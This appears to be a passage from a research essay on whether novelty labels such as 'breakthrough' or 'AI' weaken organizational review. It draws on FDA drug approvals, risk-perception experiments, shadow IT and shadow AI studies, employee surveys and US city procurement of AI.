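An official label can change a process directly, regardless of how people feel about the word. In a 2018 letter to the medical journal *JAMA*, Jeremy Puthumana, Joshua Wallach and Joseph Ross of Yale examined every breakthrough drug that the FDA approved from 2012 to 2017. They covered 46 drugs and 89 pivotal trials, the main trials supporting approval, according to MDedge's *Breakthrough drugs approved with less stringent criteria*. These trials were often small and commonly lacked randomization, blinding or a control group. Many measured a proxy for what patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage instead of survival. MDedge's *About half of FDA expedited approvals lack double-blind trials* reports that more than half of the approvals rested on a single pivotal trial.

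Ross told CNN, in an email quoted in The Scientist's *Questions Raised About "Breakthrough" Therapies' Clinical Support*, that approvals of other drugs generally rest on longer and larger trials. The word "breakthrough" may not have influenced anyone, even though this difference looks like weaker review under a novelty label. Congress created the designation to speed up drugs with encouraging early results, and these drugs treat serious diseases, for which large controlled trials can be slow or hard to justify. Companies could have run the same trials, and the FDA could have accepted them, under a neutral name such as "category B".

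On the fast track, the FDA asks for less evidence from trials but puts more expert time into each drug. This includes intensive guidance from an early stage and the involvement of senior managers and experienced review staff (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022). Chandra and colleagues report little evidence that breakthrough drugs are less safe. *Special FDA designations for drug development* describes mixed results on whether they work better. One comparison of 58 new drugs found no significant difference in response rates, while another found higher benefit on only two of four scales.

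The designation also doesn't track real newness very closely. Brennan (2018), in *Breakthrough Designation*, notes that only 25 of the 46 drugs were first in class, meaning that they worked in a way no approved drug had before.

An organization might have its own fast track, such as a two-page form for "frontier pilots" instead of the usual twenty pages. The invoice tool would then get a lighter review than the email connector, even from a reviewer who found the word "frontier" ridiculous. Because the rule would cause this difference, the organization would need to change the rule, and training reviewers to resist hype would not help.

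### How expected benefits can lower perceived risk

Praise for a product's benefits could weaken a security review even if the praise never mentions security. One possible explanation is the affect heuristic, which Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) describe in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They propose that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by consulting their overall good or bad feeling about it. Someone who likes the idea of nuclear power, for example, will tend to rate it as both useful and safe.

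People usually give technologies lower ratings for benefit when they rate them higher for risk. This is odd because risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together. Useful technologies may be dangerous or safe, but a dangerous technology with little use is unlikely to stay legal.

Finucane and colleagues first tested whether haste strengthens this pattern. They asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to chemical plants. Half could take as long as they liked, and the rest had about five seconds per rating. For each item, the researchers correlated risk and benefit ratings across students. The correlations averaged −0.12 without a deadline and −0.37 with one. For alcoholic drinks, they were 0.07 and −0.71. When the researchers instead correlated each student's ratings across items, the difference was smaller and only borderline significant.

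The second experiment is more relevant to a sales pitch. American students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risk or only benefit. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, discussed secure and plentiful energy and left out accidents. If people judge risk and benefit separately, this text shouldn't change how risky they think nuclear power is.

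In about half of the 657 trials, the texts moved the rating they addressed in the intended direction. Within that half, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time, and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the US and UK. The table gives the average change in the 1-to-10 rating that each text did not address.

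| What the text said | Rating it did not address | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits are high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | −0.14 |
| Risks are high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | +0.74 |

Reading about high benefits therefore made the technologies seem safer, by a little over half a point. That could change the decision in a borderline case, but it wouldn't make an alarming tool seem harmless. The affect heuristic can just as easily make reviewers too cautious. Text about high risks had a larger effect, so a reviewer who first reads a report of an agent emptying a bank account may undervalue a good tool.

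Efendić and colleagues point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the effect. People may instead be reasoning that society would not rely on something so useful if it were very dangerous. The distinction matters little for a reviewer, since in both cases people rate the risk lower without any new information about it.

For this to apply to novelty framing, the label has to raise the expected benefit, and the higher expected benefit has to lower the perceived risk. The public's response to "breakthrough" supports the first step, and the experiments on nuclear power and the other topics support the second. The physicians' answers suggest that the second step may not always follow the first. Of the physicians, 77% thought "breakthrough" implied high-quality evidence of greater effectiveness, but only 26% thought it implied such evidence of greater safety.

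Written rules probably offer some protection, depending on which questions reviewers must answer. "Which mailboxes can this tool read?" has a factual answer that doesn't change if the reviewer likes the tool. "Rate the overall risk as low, medium or high" is almost the question that the students answered. The affect heuristic can influence the review more if the form relies on the second kind of question, or if the reviewer has only ten minutes to complete it before a meeting.

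### The label "AI"

"AI" is a less flattering label than "breakthrough", and experiments on its effects have had mixed results. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes a placebo study in which a system labeled "AI" gave none of the help that the label implied. Participants did a Fitts' law task, a standard test of how quickly people can point at targets. The label raised the performance they expected but did not affect their actual performance, how hard they found the task or how usable they thought the system was.

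This is mildly reassuring for organizations that try products before buying them, because using a product can correct inflated expectations. But a trial corrects only expectations about things its users can notice. Staff would soon notice if the invoice tool were slow, but they could use it for a month without learning that it follows instructions in a stranger's email.

The label "AI" seems to put shoppers off. Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* summarizes experiments by Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu with more than 1,000 American adults. In one, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they included the term "artificial intelligence". The group that saw the term was less willing to buy the television. The result held across eight categories of product and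 service, and was stronger for risky purchases such as medical devices and financial services. Cicek attributes it to lower emotional trust.

These experiments may have compared one novelty label with another. Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that purchase intention fell "whenever we mentioned 'AI' versus 'high tech'". If the other group read "high tech", the experiments show that people like the "AI" label less, but not that shoppers would prefer a plain television to a high-tech one. That would make them weaker evidence than they first appear that a novelty label makes people more careful, and most careful where mistakes do the most harm.

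A shopper who distrusts AI can also decline to buy the product. A security reviewer at a company whose chief executive wants agents may distrust AI just as much and still have to process the request, so that distrust is useful only if it leads the reviewer to ask a question or set a condition.

People also dislike finding AI where a company has denied using it. In *AI-washing* (2025), an experiment with about 400 participants, some read about a company that said it used no AI, and others read about one that said the same but secretly used it. The second group thought worse of its company, by almost a full standard deviation, and was less willing to buy from it. The manager who submits the invoice tool as an "email connector" might get it through review more easily, but reviewers who later discovered the language model inside it could well feel deceived and examine that manager's next request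 more harshly.

Expertise also appears to matter. In 2025, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported in the *Journal of Marketing* that people who know less about AI tend to be more open to using it. They suggest that AI seems more magical to people who don't understand it, particularly when it does something that appears to need human qualities. People who knew less about AI did not see it as more capable or more ethical than others did, so confidence in the technology can't explain their enthusiasm.

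If this applied at work, the reviewers least able to examine an agent would also be the most inclined to welcome it. Lack of expertise would then make reviewers more susceptible to the label, as well as being a rival explanation for weak review. But Tully and colleagues studied people's willingness to use AI themselves. A reviewer who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday may still be strict about giving an agent access to payments, and someone whose job is to find faults may ask for documentation when a system seems mysterious.

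### Experiments in which novelty counts against an idea

Other research suggests that people distrust new ideas even when they say they want them. In 2012, Jennifer Mueller, Shimul Melwani and Jack Goncalo published experiments in *Psychological Science* in which they made some participants feel uncertain, then used a reaction-time test to measure whether people linked creativity with pleasant or unpleasant words. Uncertain participants showed what the researchers called a bias against creativity, compared with practicality, although they said they valued creative ideas. In a second experiment, the researchers made some participants less tolerant of uncertainty, and those participants were also worse at recognizing that an idea for a new running shoe was creative.

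Reviewing software largely means dealing with uncertainty, so the bias might be stronger in a security team than among these participants. The bias also makes an organization's official enthusiasm for innovation a poor guide to how its reviewers will react. However, the participants were judging creativity rather than harm, which reviewers are supposed to judge.

A field experiment on research funding comes closer to organizational review, because it used expert evaluators whose scores had consequences. Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl published it in *Management Science* in 2016. They randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals at a leading research university, so the most sceptical experts could not choose the most unusual proposals. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field,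 perhaps because they could see more of the flaws.

This is the strongest evidence here that trained evaluators may be harder on new things, and the finding about expertise suggests that someone who builds agents would give the invoice tool a tougher review. Two differences limit how well the study applies to reviews of AI agents. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by looking for unusual combinations of topics in the proposals, so they tested the effect of actual novelty, not of a label. The proposals also competed for limited money, whereas a security team can approve every request it receives.

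A low score also doesn't show that evaluators examined a proposal thoroughly. They might mark down an unusual proposal because they found a specific weakness or because they can't picture it working.

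## Studies of employees who use unapproved technology

Participants in the experiments on labels judged what researchers showed them, but employees can also start using a tool without asking anyone to judge it. Shadow IT is technology that employees or departments use without the IT department's knowledge or approval, and researchers were studying it long before ChatGPT. Much of that research covered ordinary technology, such as cloud services, smartphones and small applications that departments built for themselves, so it provides a useful baseline for AI. If employees skip review of ordinary technology for the same reasons that they skip review of AI, novelty framing explains less of why they skip it.

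### Causes and consequences of shadow IT

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 academic works published between January 2000 and August 2018. It sorted the causes into twelve themes and counted how many works mentioned each.

| Cause of shadow IT | Share of works that mention it |
|---|---|
| Official systems do the job badly | 41% |
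| The IT department and the business units misunderstand each other | 41% |
| Employees want to perform well, or copy their colleagues | 30% |
| Technology is easy to obtain | 21% |
| The IT department is slow | 21% |
| Employees expect lower costs | 19% |
| Employees know more about IT than they used to | 17% |
| Policies are missing or weak | 12% |
| Business conditions are uncertain | 10% |
| Employees don't know the policies | 8% |
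| The IT department lacks skills or staff | 7% |
| A business unit has lost power and wants it back | 4% |

The percentages measure how often researchers discussed a cause, which may differ from how often it occurs. More than half of the works were qualitative, mostly interviews and case studies, and only five used experiments.

Novelty is not among the listed reasons for using unapproved technology. Klotz and colleagues use the word only to name a category that separates unofficial technology from the misuse of official technology, and they mention innovation as a benefit that shadow IT can bring. The typical user in these works is trying to finish a task that the official system makes harder. Some IT departments, for example, demanded extensive documentation even for small pilot projects. An employee in that position would probably set up an ordinary email connector as readily as a frontier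 agent.

This is only modest evidence against a novelty effect, because few of these researchers seem to have looked for one. Klotz and colleagues began with a list of themes from an earlier review, and their examples of theories used in the field don't include management fashion. Employees may also not notice the effect in themselves. Someone who tried a tool because everyone was talking about it would probably tell an interviewer that it saved time.

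The review also distinguishes shadow IT from *business-managed IT*, which a department buys or runs with the IT department's knowledge. If the accounts department pays for the invoice tool from its own budget and tells nobody, the tool is shadow IT. If it tells the IT department, which then decides which mailboxes the tool can read, the tool is business-managed and still gets the most important check despite the irregular purchase. A survey that counts every tool outside the IT department's control may therefore overstate how much review employees skip.

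Once the IT department finds a hidden tool, it can shut the tool down, take it over, share responsibility for it or leave it with the department that uses it. Shutting down every hidden tool would mean losing some benefits. A third of the works mention higher productivity as a result of shadow IT or business-managed IT, and a quarter mention innovation. A third also mention security or privacy risks.

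In one study in the review, all ten IT managers interviewed raised security threats, but only four of the ten business managers did. When a department skips review, the people who make the decision may see fewer of the risks, whatever the tool is called.

### How employees justify breaking the rules

An employee who knowingly skips a review needs a way to feel all right about it. In 1957, the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed that young offenders avoid guilt and shame by justifying their actions to themselves before they break a rule. They called these justifications techniques of neutralization.

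*Justifying Shadow IT Usage* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2015) applies the idea to software. A clerk who connects the invoice tool without asking might think that doing so hurts nobody (denial of injury), that the security team's rules are unreasonable (condemnation of the condemners), or that suppliers would otherwise go unpaid (defense of necessity). She might also feel that years of good work entitle her to one small breach (the metaphor of the ledger).

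None of these excuses requires the tool to be new, but calling it new could make some of them easier to believe. If the clerk has read that agents will transform accounting, she may more readily think that the security team is behind the times.

Haag and Eckhardt expected people to rely less on such excuses when a rule explicitly prohibits the tool in question. Their paper presents this hypothesis and a planned experiment, but no results. If they are right, people would rely more on these excuses for new technology than for older technology, because organizations can't write a specific rule about a product before they know it exists. But this difference would come from the technology actually being new, and it would disappear once the organization updated its policy.

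Silic, Barlow and Back (2017), in *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence*, surveyed employees at four organizations and measured both their intention to use shadow IT and their actual use of it. The "metaphor of the ledger", the excuse that past good work makes up for breaking a rule, predicted both. This fits ordinary non-compliance better than novelty framing, since that excuse doesn't depend on the tool. The excuse may not matter everywhere, though. Haag and Eckhardt describe an earlier study of password sharing in which the ledger had no significant effect but necessity did. In that study, messages from management that challenged people's excuses worked about as well as warnings about punishment.

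A later study is more relevant to the question of novelty because it includes people who follow the rules. Haag, Eckhardt and Schwarz (2019), in *The Acceptance of Justifications among Shadow IT Users and Nonusers*, compared how readily users and nonusers of shadow IT accept excuses for it. Users were influenced by how much rule-breaking they saw around them. Nonusers accepted a colleague's excuses if they expected shadow IT to bring benefits.

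A reviewer or manager is often a nonuser in this sense. Someone who would never connect an unapproved tool to the company's mailboxes might forgive a colleague who did so if they expected large savings from it. The experiments on "breakthrough" drugs suggest that a novelty label can raise the public's expectations of benefit. The label could therefore weaken the response to a skipped review even if it didn't cause anyone to skip it. This is an inference from two separate findings, and people might be just as forgiving about an email connector with a convincing business case and no novelty label.

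Attitudes also vary between people who face the same rules. Van Acken, Jansen and colleagues collected 450 survey responses at one large professional services company and interviewed 32 employees for *Who is the IT Department Anyway*. Some were averse to risk and others tolerated it. *Shadow IT Behavior of Financial Executives in Germany and Italy* reports that Italian executives responded to the threat of sanctions and the risk of a breach as the researchers had predicted. Among the Germans, greater confidence in their own IT abilities led to a self-service culture that outweighed both awareness of cybersecurity and a strong policy. Such confidence could lead people to skip review of any tool they think they understand, including a familiar one.

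### Unapproved AI at Australian infrastructure operators

Shadow AI refers to AI tools that employees use without approval. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people at 27 operators of critical infrastructure. These organizations have strong reasons to be careful; ten were in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. Most participants were executives, senior managers or heads of digital and data teams. The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes and took place between December 2025 and April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work.

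Participants at 26 of the 27 organizations reported shadow AI and described it as common. One estimated that 80 or 90% of people used it. Another admitted using it to prepare a technical report. The remaining organization had observed none, which its representative attributed to blocking unapproved AI tools early and thoroughly.

Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft reports and emails, summarize documents, look up regulations and get help with code. The researchers call these systems "frontier AI", but staff often used them for ordinary work such as preparing slides. This use still exposed information. Participants mentioned employees uploading engineering drawings, regulatory submissions and, in one case, code containing personal information. Participants generally considered the incidents minor and found no malicious intent.

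Participants reported no shadow agents. They described people who typed questions into a chatbot and read the answers, without connecting it to other systems. One reason may be that agents need access to those systems. An employee can paste an invoice into ChatGPT in seconds, but an agent can't enter payments until someone gives it an account in the accounting system. If only administrators can create that account, a check remains even when the employee never submits a request.

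But the finding depends on what senior people could see, and only one of the 32 participants worked mainly in security and risk. Some participants described administrators who could install anything. One said that staff had built their own systems for searching internal documents with a language model, and that the organization found out only when the staff wanted to share them. A hidden agent could escape notice in the same way. The finding suggests that shadow agents were not yet an obvious problem at these organizations, but it is weaker evidence that none existed.

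### Which of the seven drivers involve novelty

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues identified seven drivers of shadow AI. The last column of the table shows which of them involve novelty framing.

| Driver | What participants described | Connection with novelty framing |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity pressure | AI saves time on routine writing and helps staff meet deadlines | None |
| Easy access | Public tools cost little or nothing and work on any phone | None |
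| Executive signalling | Leaders' enthusiasm for AI innovation seems to permit experiments | Likely |
| Poor internal systems | Databases are old and fragmented, and approved tools are limited | None |
| Gaps in governing approved technology | Vendors switch on AI features, and administrators install tools without approval | None |
| Limited understanding of AI | Staff lack training and decide for themselves what is acceptable | Real newness, not the label |
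| Slow planning and approval | Budgets and regulatory cycles run for years | Little |

Executive signalling is the only driver that clearly resembles novelty framing. Several participants said that leaders' interest in AI encouraged staff to explore it before formal rules covered it. Employees inferred that they didn't need a review, so nobody had to waive one. This could be a common way for a label to weaken review, and it would leave no record of a decision.

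The evidence for this is thin, however. The interviews were about AI, so they can't show whether the same executives would have encouraged experiments with a new scheduling program. The executives may also have been enthusiastic because AI was useful rather than new. The participants were mostly senior people describing how the rest of the staff interpreted the signals, and an employee who already wanted to use ChatGPT might use the chief executive's enthusiasm as an excuse.

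Easy access is the simplest of the other drivers. Participants pointed out that a licence is easy to buy and that everyone already has an AI tool on their phone. Easy access could encourage the use of an email connector just as much.

Slow approval is slightly more closely connected to novelty. One participant complained that an organization with five-year planning cycles isn't nimble enough to exploit an emerging technology. The pace of AI development makes the delay more frustrating, but the planning cycle causes it and would delay a payroll system too. Approved tools also needed a budget, which added to the delay. Employees could get a public tool free, so some organizations tolerated shadow AI until they could pay for a replacement.

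When vendors switch on AI features in existing products, the change can be easy to miss, which is almost the opposite of novelty framing. One participant said that references to AI in an update may be "embedded in small text". Because the organization has already approved the product, the new feature can bypass change approval. At one organization, AI analysis of data that employees were allowed to see could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule. Here a more prominent label might have improved the review by alerting someone that the product had changed.

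Familiarity can also make reviewers less demanding. Some participants trusted large AI suppliers for their reputations and thought existing purchasing checks could handle the risk. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also found that organizations became more tolerant of shadow AI when repeated use caused no visible harm. Both patterns suggest that scrutiny may fall as a technology becomes ordinary, much as the theory of late adopters predicts.

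### Blocking, monitoring and approved tools

The organizations in the CSIRO study combined several controls. Only a few blocked all unapproved AI tools, but all the organizations blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI system, after government advice. So organizations can uniformly refuse a new AI product when an outside authority advises them to.

Most participants doubted that blocking would eliminate shadow AI. Employees can use their own phones, and can photograph a work screen if the computer prevents copying. Several participants feared that a ban would make matters worse by hiding employees' use from the organization. These opinions were based on experience, but Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues did not measure use before and after a ban. Only one organization reported success, and its staff may have moved to devices it could not see. Blocking might still reduce the amount of company data that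 reaches public tools.

More commonly, organizations monitored employees with software that showed which AI services they visited and detected sensitive data leaving the network. At one organization, this software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Several participants preferred to talk to the employees concerned, and some used the records to decide which tools to provide. Monitoring can lead to a review, but it isn't a review gate because it happens after the employee has chosen the tool and often after the data has left the network.

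A few organizations used formal waivers, in which someone accepts the risk of an unapproved tool. Another disabled certain high-risk features, including agents, but left the rest of the product available, which is sensible extra scrutiny for a newer capability.

Many organizations provided an approved tool, most often Microsoft Copilot, hoping employees would switch. Participants thought this reduced the risk, but approved tools did not fully displace public ones. Some employees had formed a habit before the approved tool arrived, and others found it less capable or harder to get. Klotz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which users and non-users of a shadow system found the official system equally useful. These findings suggest that improving the approved tool may help less than managers expect.

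Nearly all the organizations also relied on training, but it focused on protecting data and rarely addressed shadow AI directly. One participant called shadow AI a new variant of organizations' long-standing problem with shadow IT. The interviews mostly support that view, since five of the seven drivers have close counterparts in the older research. The exceptions are executive signalling and the difficulty of understanding AI.

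### What employees report in large surveys

Interviews with senior people can miss what employees do privately, so surveys of employees are a useful check. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025 (Melbourne Business School, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, 2025). The findings about work come from a smaller group of more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

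*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025) found that 70% of employees who used AI at work said they used free public tools, while 42% said they used tools their employer provided. Some people used both, since the figures add up to more than 100%. This is consistent with the CSIRO finding that approved tools don't fully replace public ones. Using a free tool doesn't prove that someone broke a rule, because only about two in five employees said their organization had a policy or guidance on generative AI. But 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

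In a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, almost half of employees had uploaded company information, such as financial or customer data, to a public AI tool. The rate was 67% where employers had banned generative AI, 56% where a policy guided its use, 38% where employees were unsure whether a policy existed and 33% where there was no policy. The university and KPMG suggest that outright bans may be ineffective.

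The figures can't settle that question. The survey put these questions only to people who use AI at work, and a ban removes the most obedient employees from that group. Those who remain have already ignored one rule, so a high rate of uploading among them is unsurprising. If a ban cuts the number of AI users at a company from 60 to 15, and ten of those 15 upload company data, the rate is 67%. A rate of only 33% among the original 60 would mean 20 people uploading data. An employer may also introduce a ban because employees have already leaked something. Only 6% of employees reported a ban.

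The survey offers some evidence against enthusiasm as the main cause. In the 17 countries with comparable 2022 figures, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67% by 2024, yet trust in AI at work fell meaningfully in ten of them. Fear may have played a part, since 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. A vendor's claim that AI will transform work could add to that fear, but so could seeing a colleague finish early by using AI.

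The computer maker Lenovo later published a survey that it says covered 6,000 full-time employees of organizations with at least 1,000 staff, questioned in December 2025 and January 2026. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports that between one-fifth and one-third of workers used AI outside the IT department's influence and governance. This could include tools that a department openly manages for itself. 70% said that stricter policies on AI use would reassure them, so employees as a group are not simply impatient with rules.

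*Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports on a survey commissioned by PagerDuty, a software company. The 1,250 respondents, surveyed in April 2026, were office professionals in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US who worked outside IT at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Two-thirds had used AI at work while believing that company policy did not permit it, although Janke describes this once as a share of all respondents and once as a share of those who had used AI.

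In the same survey, 72% thought they understood how to use AI for their own job better than the team responsible for managing it. They may well be right about their jobs, but someone can know how to get a good summary from a chatbot without knowing where the data goes. This attitude would make it easy for employees to justify breaking the rules by criticizing that team ("condemning the condemners").

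The survey also gives a rough indication of how much novelty matters. Among people who used AI outside work, 24% described it as transformational. Even if all of them had also broken the rules at work, they would make up little more than a third of the rule-breakers. The two percentages may not cover exactly the same people, and hype can influence someone who doesn't choose the strongest word on a questionnaire. Still, most of those who used AI against the rules apparently did so without first finding it transformational. The most common reason workers gave for adopting AI in their jobs, at 45%, was a clear opportunity to work more efficiently.

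Janke reports that 81% believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leaders than to other staff. This belief was more common among middle managers and more junior employees (85%) than among senior leaders (78%). It fits the explanation that a powerful sponsor can avoid review. It could also encourage other staff to break the rules, since shadow IT users are influenced by the rule-breaking around them. But "differently" doesn't necessarily mean more leniently, and the survey measured what people believed, not how companies enforced the rules. The belief may also not be specific to AI, since the same employees might say that their company applies its travel and expenses policy differently to leaders.

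Both companies sell technology to businesses and have an interest in showing that employers need better tools. All the surveys rely on people admitting to misconduct, so the true rates could be higher. More importantly for novelty framing, none of the surveys gives a comparable figure for ordinary software. Klotz and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 80% of employees used software their IT department had not approved. The questions were too different for a direct comparison, but that figure makes it hard to argue that unapproved use began with AI.

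### The CB Financial filing

A US bank's disclosure shows that using unapproved AI can have serious consequences, although it gives little information about why the incident happened. CB Financial Services' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 11 May, states that the company's subsidiary, Community Bank, learned on 5 May of "an internal incident" in which someone handled customer information with an unauthorized AI-based application. The information included names, dates of birth and social security numbers.

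Two days later, the company decided that the volume and sensitivity of the data made the incident material, meaning important enough for investors to know about. The incident did not disrupt the bank's operations, payments or customers' access to their accounts, and the company did not expect a material effect on its finances. It promised stronger controls and more monitoring.

CB Financial Services did not identify the person, the application or the purpose, and was still investigating the cause. A law firm's commentary, WSGR Data Advisor (2026), presumes that a bank employee used the application, which is likely, but the filing does not say so. The word "unauthorized" suggests that the application had not passed the bank's normal checks, but it doesn't show whether the person was excited about AI, had a deadline to meet or didn't know that the application needed approval. Uploading the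 same records to a free file converter could have exposed them just as badly.

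## Interview studies of how public bodies buy AI

Public bodies must follow law and written policy when they buy things, which makes it easier to see any steps they skip. The same rules cover pencils, school buses and AI. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, most of them in IT or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024.

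The researchers defined AI broadly, as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. Participants mentioned chatbots, coding assistants, licence plate readers and school bus routing. None of the systems listed closely resembles the invoice tool, so the study is more useful on how cities check software than on agents. The researchers also asked participants how buying AI differed from a standard technology purchase, a comparison that the surveys of employees lack.

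### Six steps and the ways around them

Johnson and colleagues describe six steps in a full purchase:

1. Planning: an employee identifies a use for AI.
2. Solicitation: the city invites vendors to compete.
3. Review and award: employees evaluate the proposals and choose a winner.
4. Contract negotiation: the city and the vendor agree on terms.
5. Legislation: in some cities, the council votes on the contract.
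6. Deployment: staff start using the system.

Many AI purchases went through a shorter process than formal procurement. Employees can use a government purchasing card to buy things priced below the threshold at which formal procurement begins. They can also use free tools, accept donations, or join a contract that another government has already signed, which is known as piggybacking.

| Route | Solicitation and award | Contract negotiation | Council vote |
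|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap or free tool | Skipped | Usually skipped, so the vendor's terms apply | Skipped in at least one city |
| Donation | Skipped | Varies between cities | Can be skipped |
| Another government's contract | Skipped | Often skipped, so the existing terms apply | Depends on the city |

*Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) recounts that the public learned in 2018 that New Orleans police had been using Palantir software to decide where to send officers. Because Palantir had donated the software, the arrangement did not trigger the usual requirement for council debate and approval, and council members did not know it existed. Any donated product, even a filing system, could presumably have avoided council review in the same way.

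Piggybacking may be less risky because another government has already done some checking. One chief information officer said the state's contracts came with "all the compliance". But the state checked the product for its own purposes. If it had approved the invoice tool for one shared mailbox, a city that connected the tool to every mailbox would be relying on a review of a different setup. The city would also have little chance to add its own conditions.

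### Why price is a poor guide to risk

A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that cost thresholds exist to "triage risk" by dollar value. Such thresholds make sense if the main risk is wasting public money, but they work badly for software, because the harm depends more on what the software can reach than on what it costs.

Suppose a city requires formal procurement for purchases above $10,000 a year, and the invoice tool costs $300 a month. A department would pay $3,600 a year and stay below the threshold. If ten departments each bought the tool, the city would spend $36,000 a year without any single purchase crossing the threshold. A $12,000 order for desks would get more attention than the tool, even though the tool can read people's email.

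Free tools are even harder to find. One IT director said that his department could search its financial records for cheap purchases, but a free tool leaves no record of payment. He recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent. The tool could have exposed residents' information or confidential government business, and the vendor could have used that data to improve its models.

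Price once discouraged some of this use. According to *Procuring Public-Sector AI* (Silva, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a guide for local governments based on the same interviews, cost is no longer a barrier now that tools such as ChatGPT are free or cheap.

Without the threshold, vendors would have to compete for even the smallest contracts, which would be absurd for a purchase like one city's $5 generative AI pilot. A city could instead use price to decide whether vendors must compete, and what the product can access to decide whether security staff must review it.

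### Mandatory and optional IT review

IT review is separate from the six purchasing steps, so in some cities a product can skip solicitation and still get a security check. A privacy manager said employees in every department of her city had to open a ticket for an IT review before they bought new software. The IT director who described the transcription tool worked in a city where departments such as the police and schools had long run their own affairs. Those departments could choose whether to consult IT, and his department often learned about cheaper purchases only later.

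A senior IT manager said that anything involving a vendor went through centralized procurement review, including donations, because even a gift came with a contract and a description of the work. An IT analyst said her city had built its AI review into an online purchasing system it had used for years, and she was "pretty confident" of catching any AI system. Her confidence seems reasonable for products that pass through the purchasing system, but a free chatbot on an employee's phone would bypass it. The researchers kept the cities anonymous, so some of these accounts may describe the same city.

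These differences matter more than the product's name. If a police department can buy a frontier agent without consulting IT, it can buy an email connector the same way, whereas mandatory review would require a ticket for both.

### Separate reviews for AI

Three of the seven cities had created a separate AI review, run by IT staff. An employee who wanted an AI product filled in a form or opened a ticket. Specialists then assessed the risks and questioned the vendor, and they could ask for changes to the product. For systems they judged high-risk, some cities added rules on use, public reporting and regular monitoring.

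*Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that several cities required this review regardless of price. A privacy specialist in one of them said it didn't matter whether a tool was free. In such a city, the invoice tool would go to AI specialists if the manager called it a "frontier AI agent", but might get only the standard software review if the manager called it an "email connector". This is good evidence that novelty can intensify review.

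Staff in these cities worried about the technology itself, including inaccuracy, bias in the training data, systems that nobody could explain, and behaviour that changed when a vendor retrained its model. Real newness therefore seems to have prompted the extra review. The label still matters, because the review can't start until someone recognizes that a request involves AI. An employee in a hurry would therefore have a reason to leave the word "AI" out of the request.

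Sometimes nobody at the city knew that AI was involved. One city hired a company to rate its streets so it could decide where to spend construction money, and later discovered that the company's AI model was assigning the ratings. The city had bought an ordinary professional service, so it had no reason to start a software review. Other cities found, as the Australian infrastructure operators had, that vendors had added AI features to office software they already owned. In these cases, the AI wasn't reviewed because it looked ordinary, and a more prominent label would have helped.

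Reviewers' power to refuse a purchase also varied between cities. An IT director whose city council had made AI reviews mandatory turned down a vendor that called basic performance information "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and Johnson and colleagues found that many purchases went ahead even though the vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. In those cases, the review would have added paperwork without making the purchase any safer.

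One city had to reconsider a rule it had written for AI, which required officials to make a reasonable effort to ensure that their use of AI did not violate intellectual property law. A generative AI vendor had told the city that the rule disqualified its product. The official who described the exchange wondered whether the city's standards were too high or the technology too risky. Relaxing the rule would weaken the city's review in response to market pressure, but the city had added the rule in the first place because AI was new.

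Extra reviews also take staff time. Most of the cities that employed privacy specialists had two to five of them reviewing all technology purchases, and several cities made the same people responsible for AI. One of these specialists said her team had received no additional resources. Some cities saved time by approving low-risk AI systems quickly, but closer scrutiny of AI could still leave less time for reviewing ordinary software.

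### Loopholes in AI checklists

Some national governments have gone further and made officials complete a checklist before they acquire certain AI systems. In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) examined Canada's directive on automated decision-making and World Economic Forum guidelines, and spoke to officials who had seen the checklists at work in Canada, Brazil and Singapore. The checklists are another example of novelty adding scrutiny, but Zick and colleagues found three common ways AI systems can bypass them.

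Public bodies can buy AI without going through the full procurement process if the purchase costs less than a set threshold. One city hired a vendor to film parking in a historically over-policed neighbourhood and analyse the footage with AI. The study covered a single square, so it fell below the threshold. Zick and colleagues point out that pilots of new technology are small by definition.

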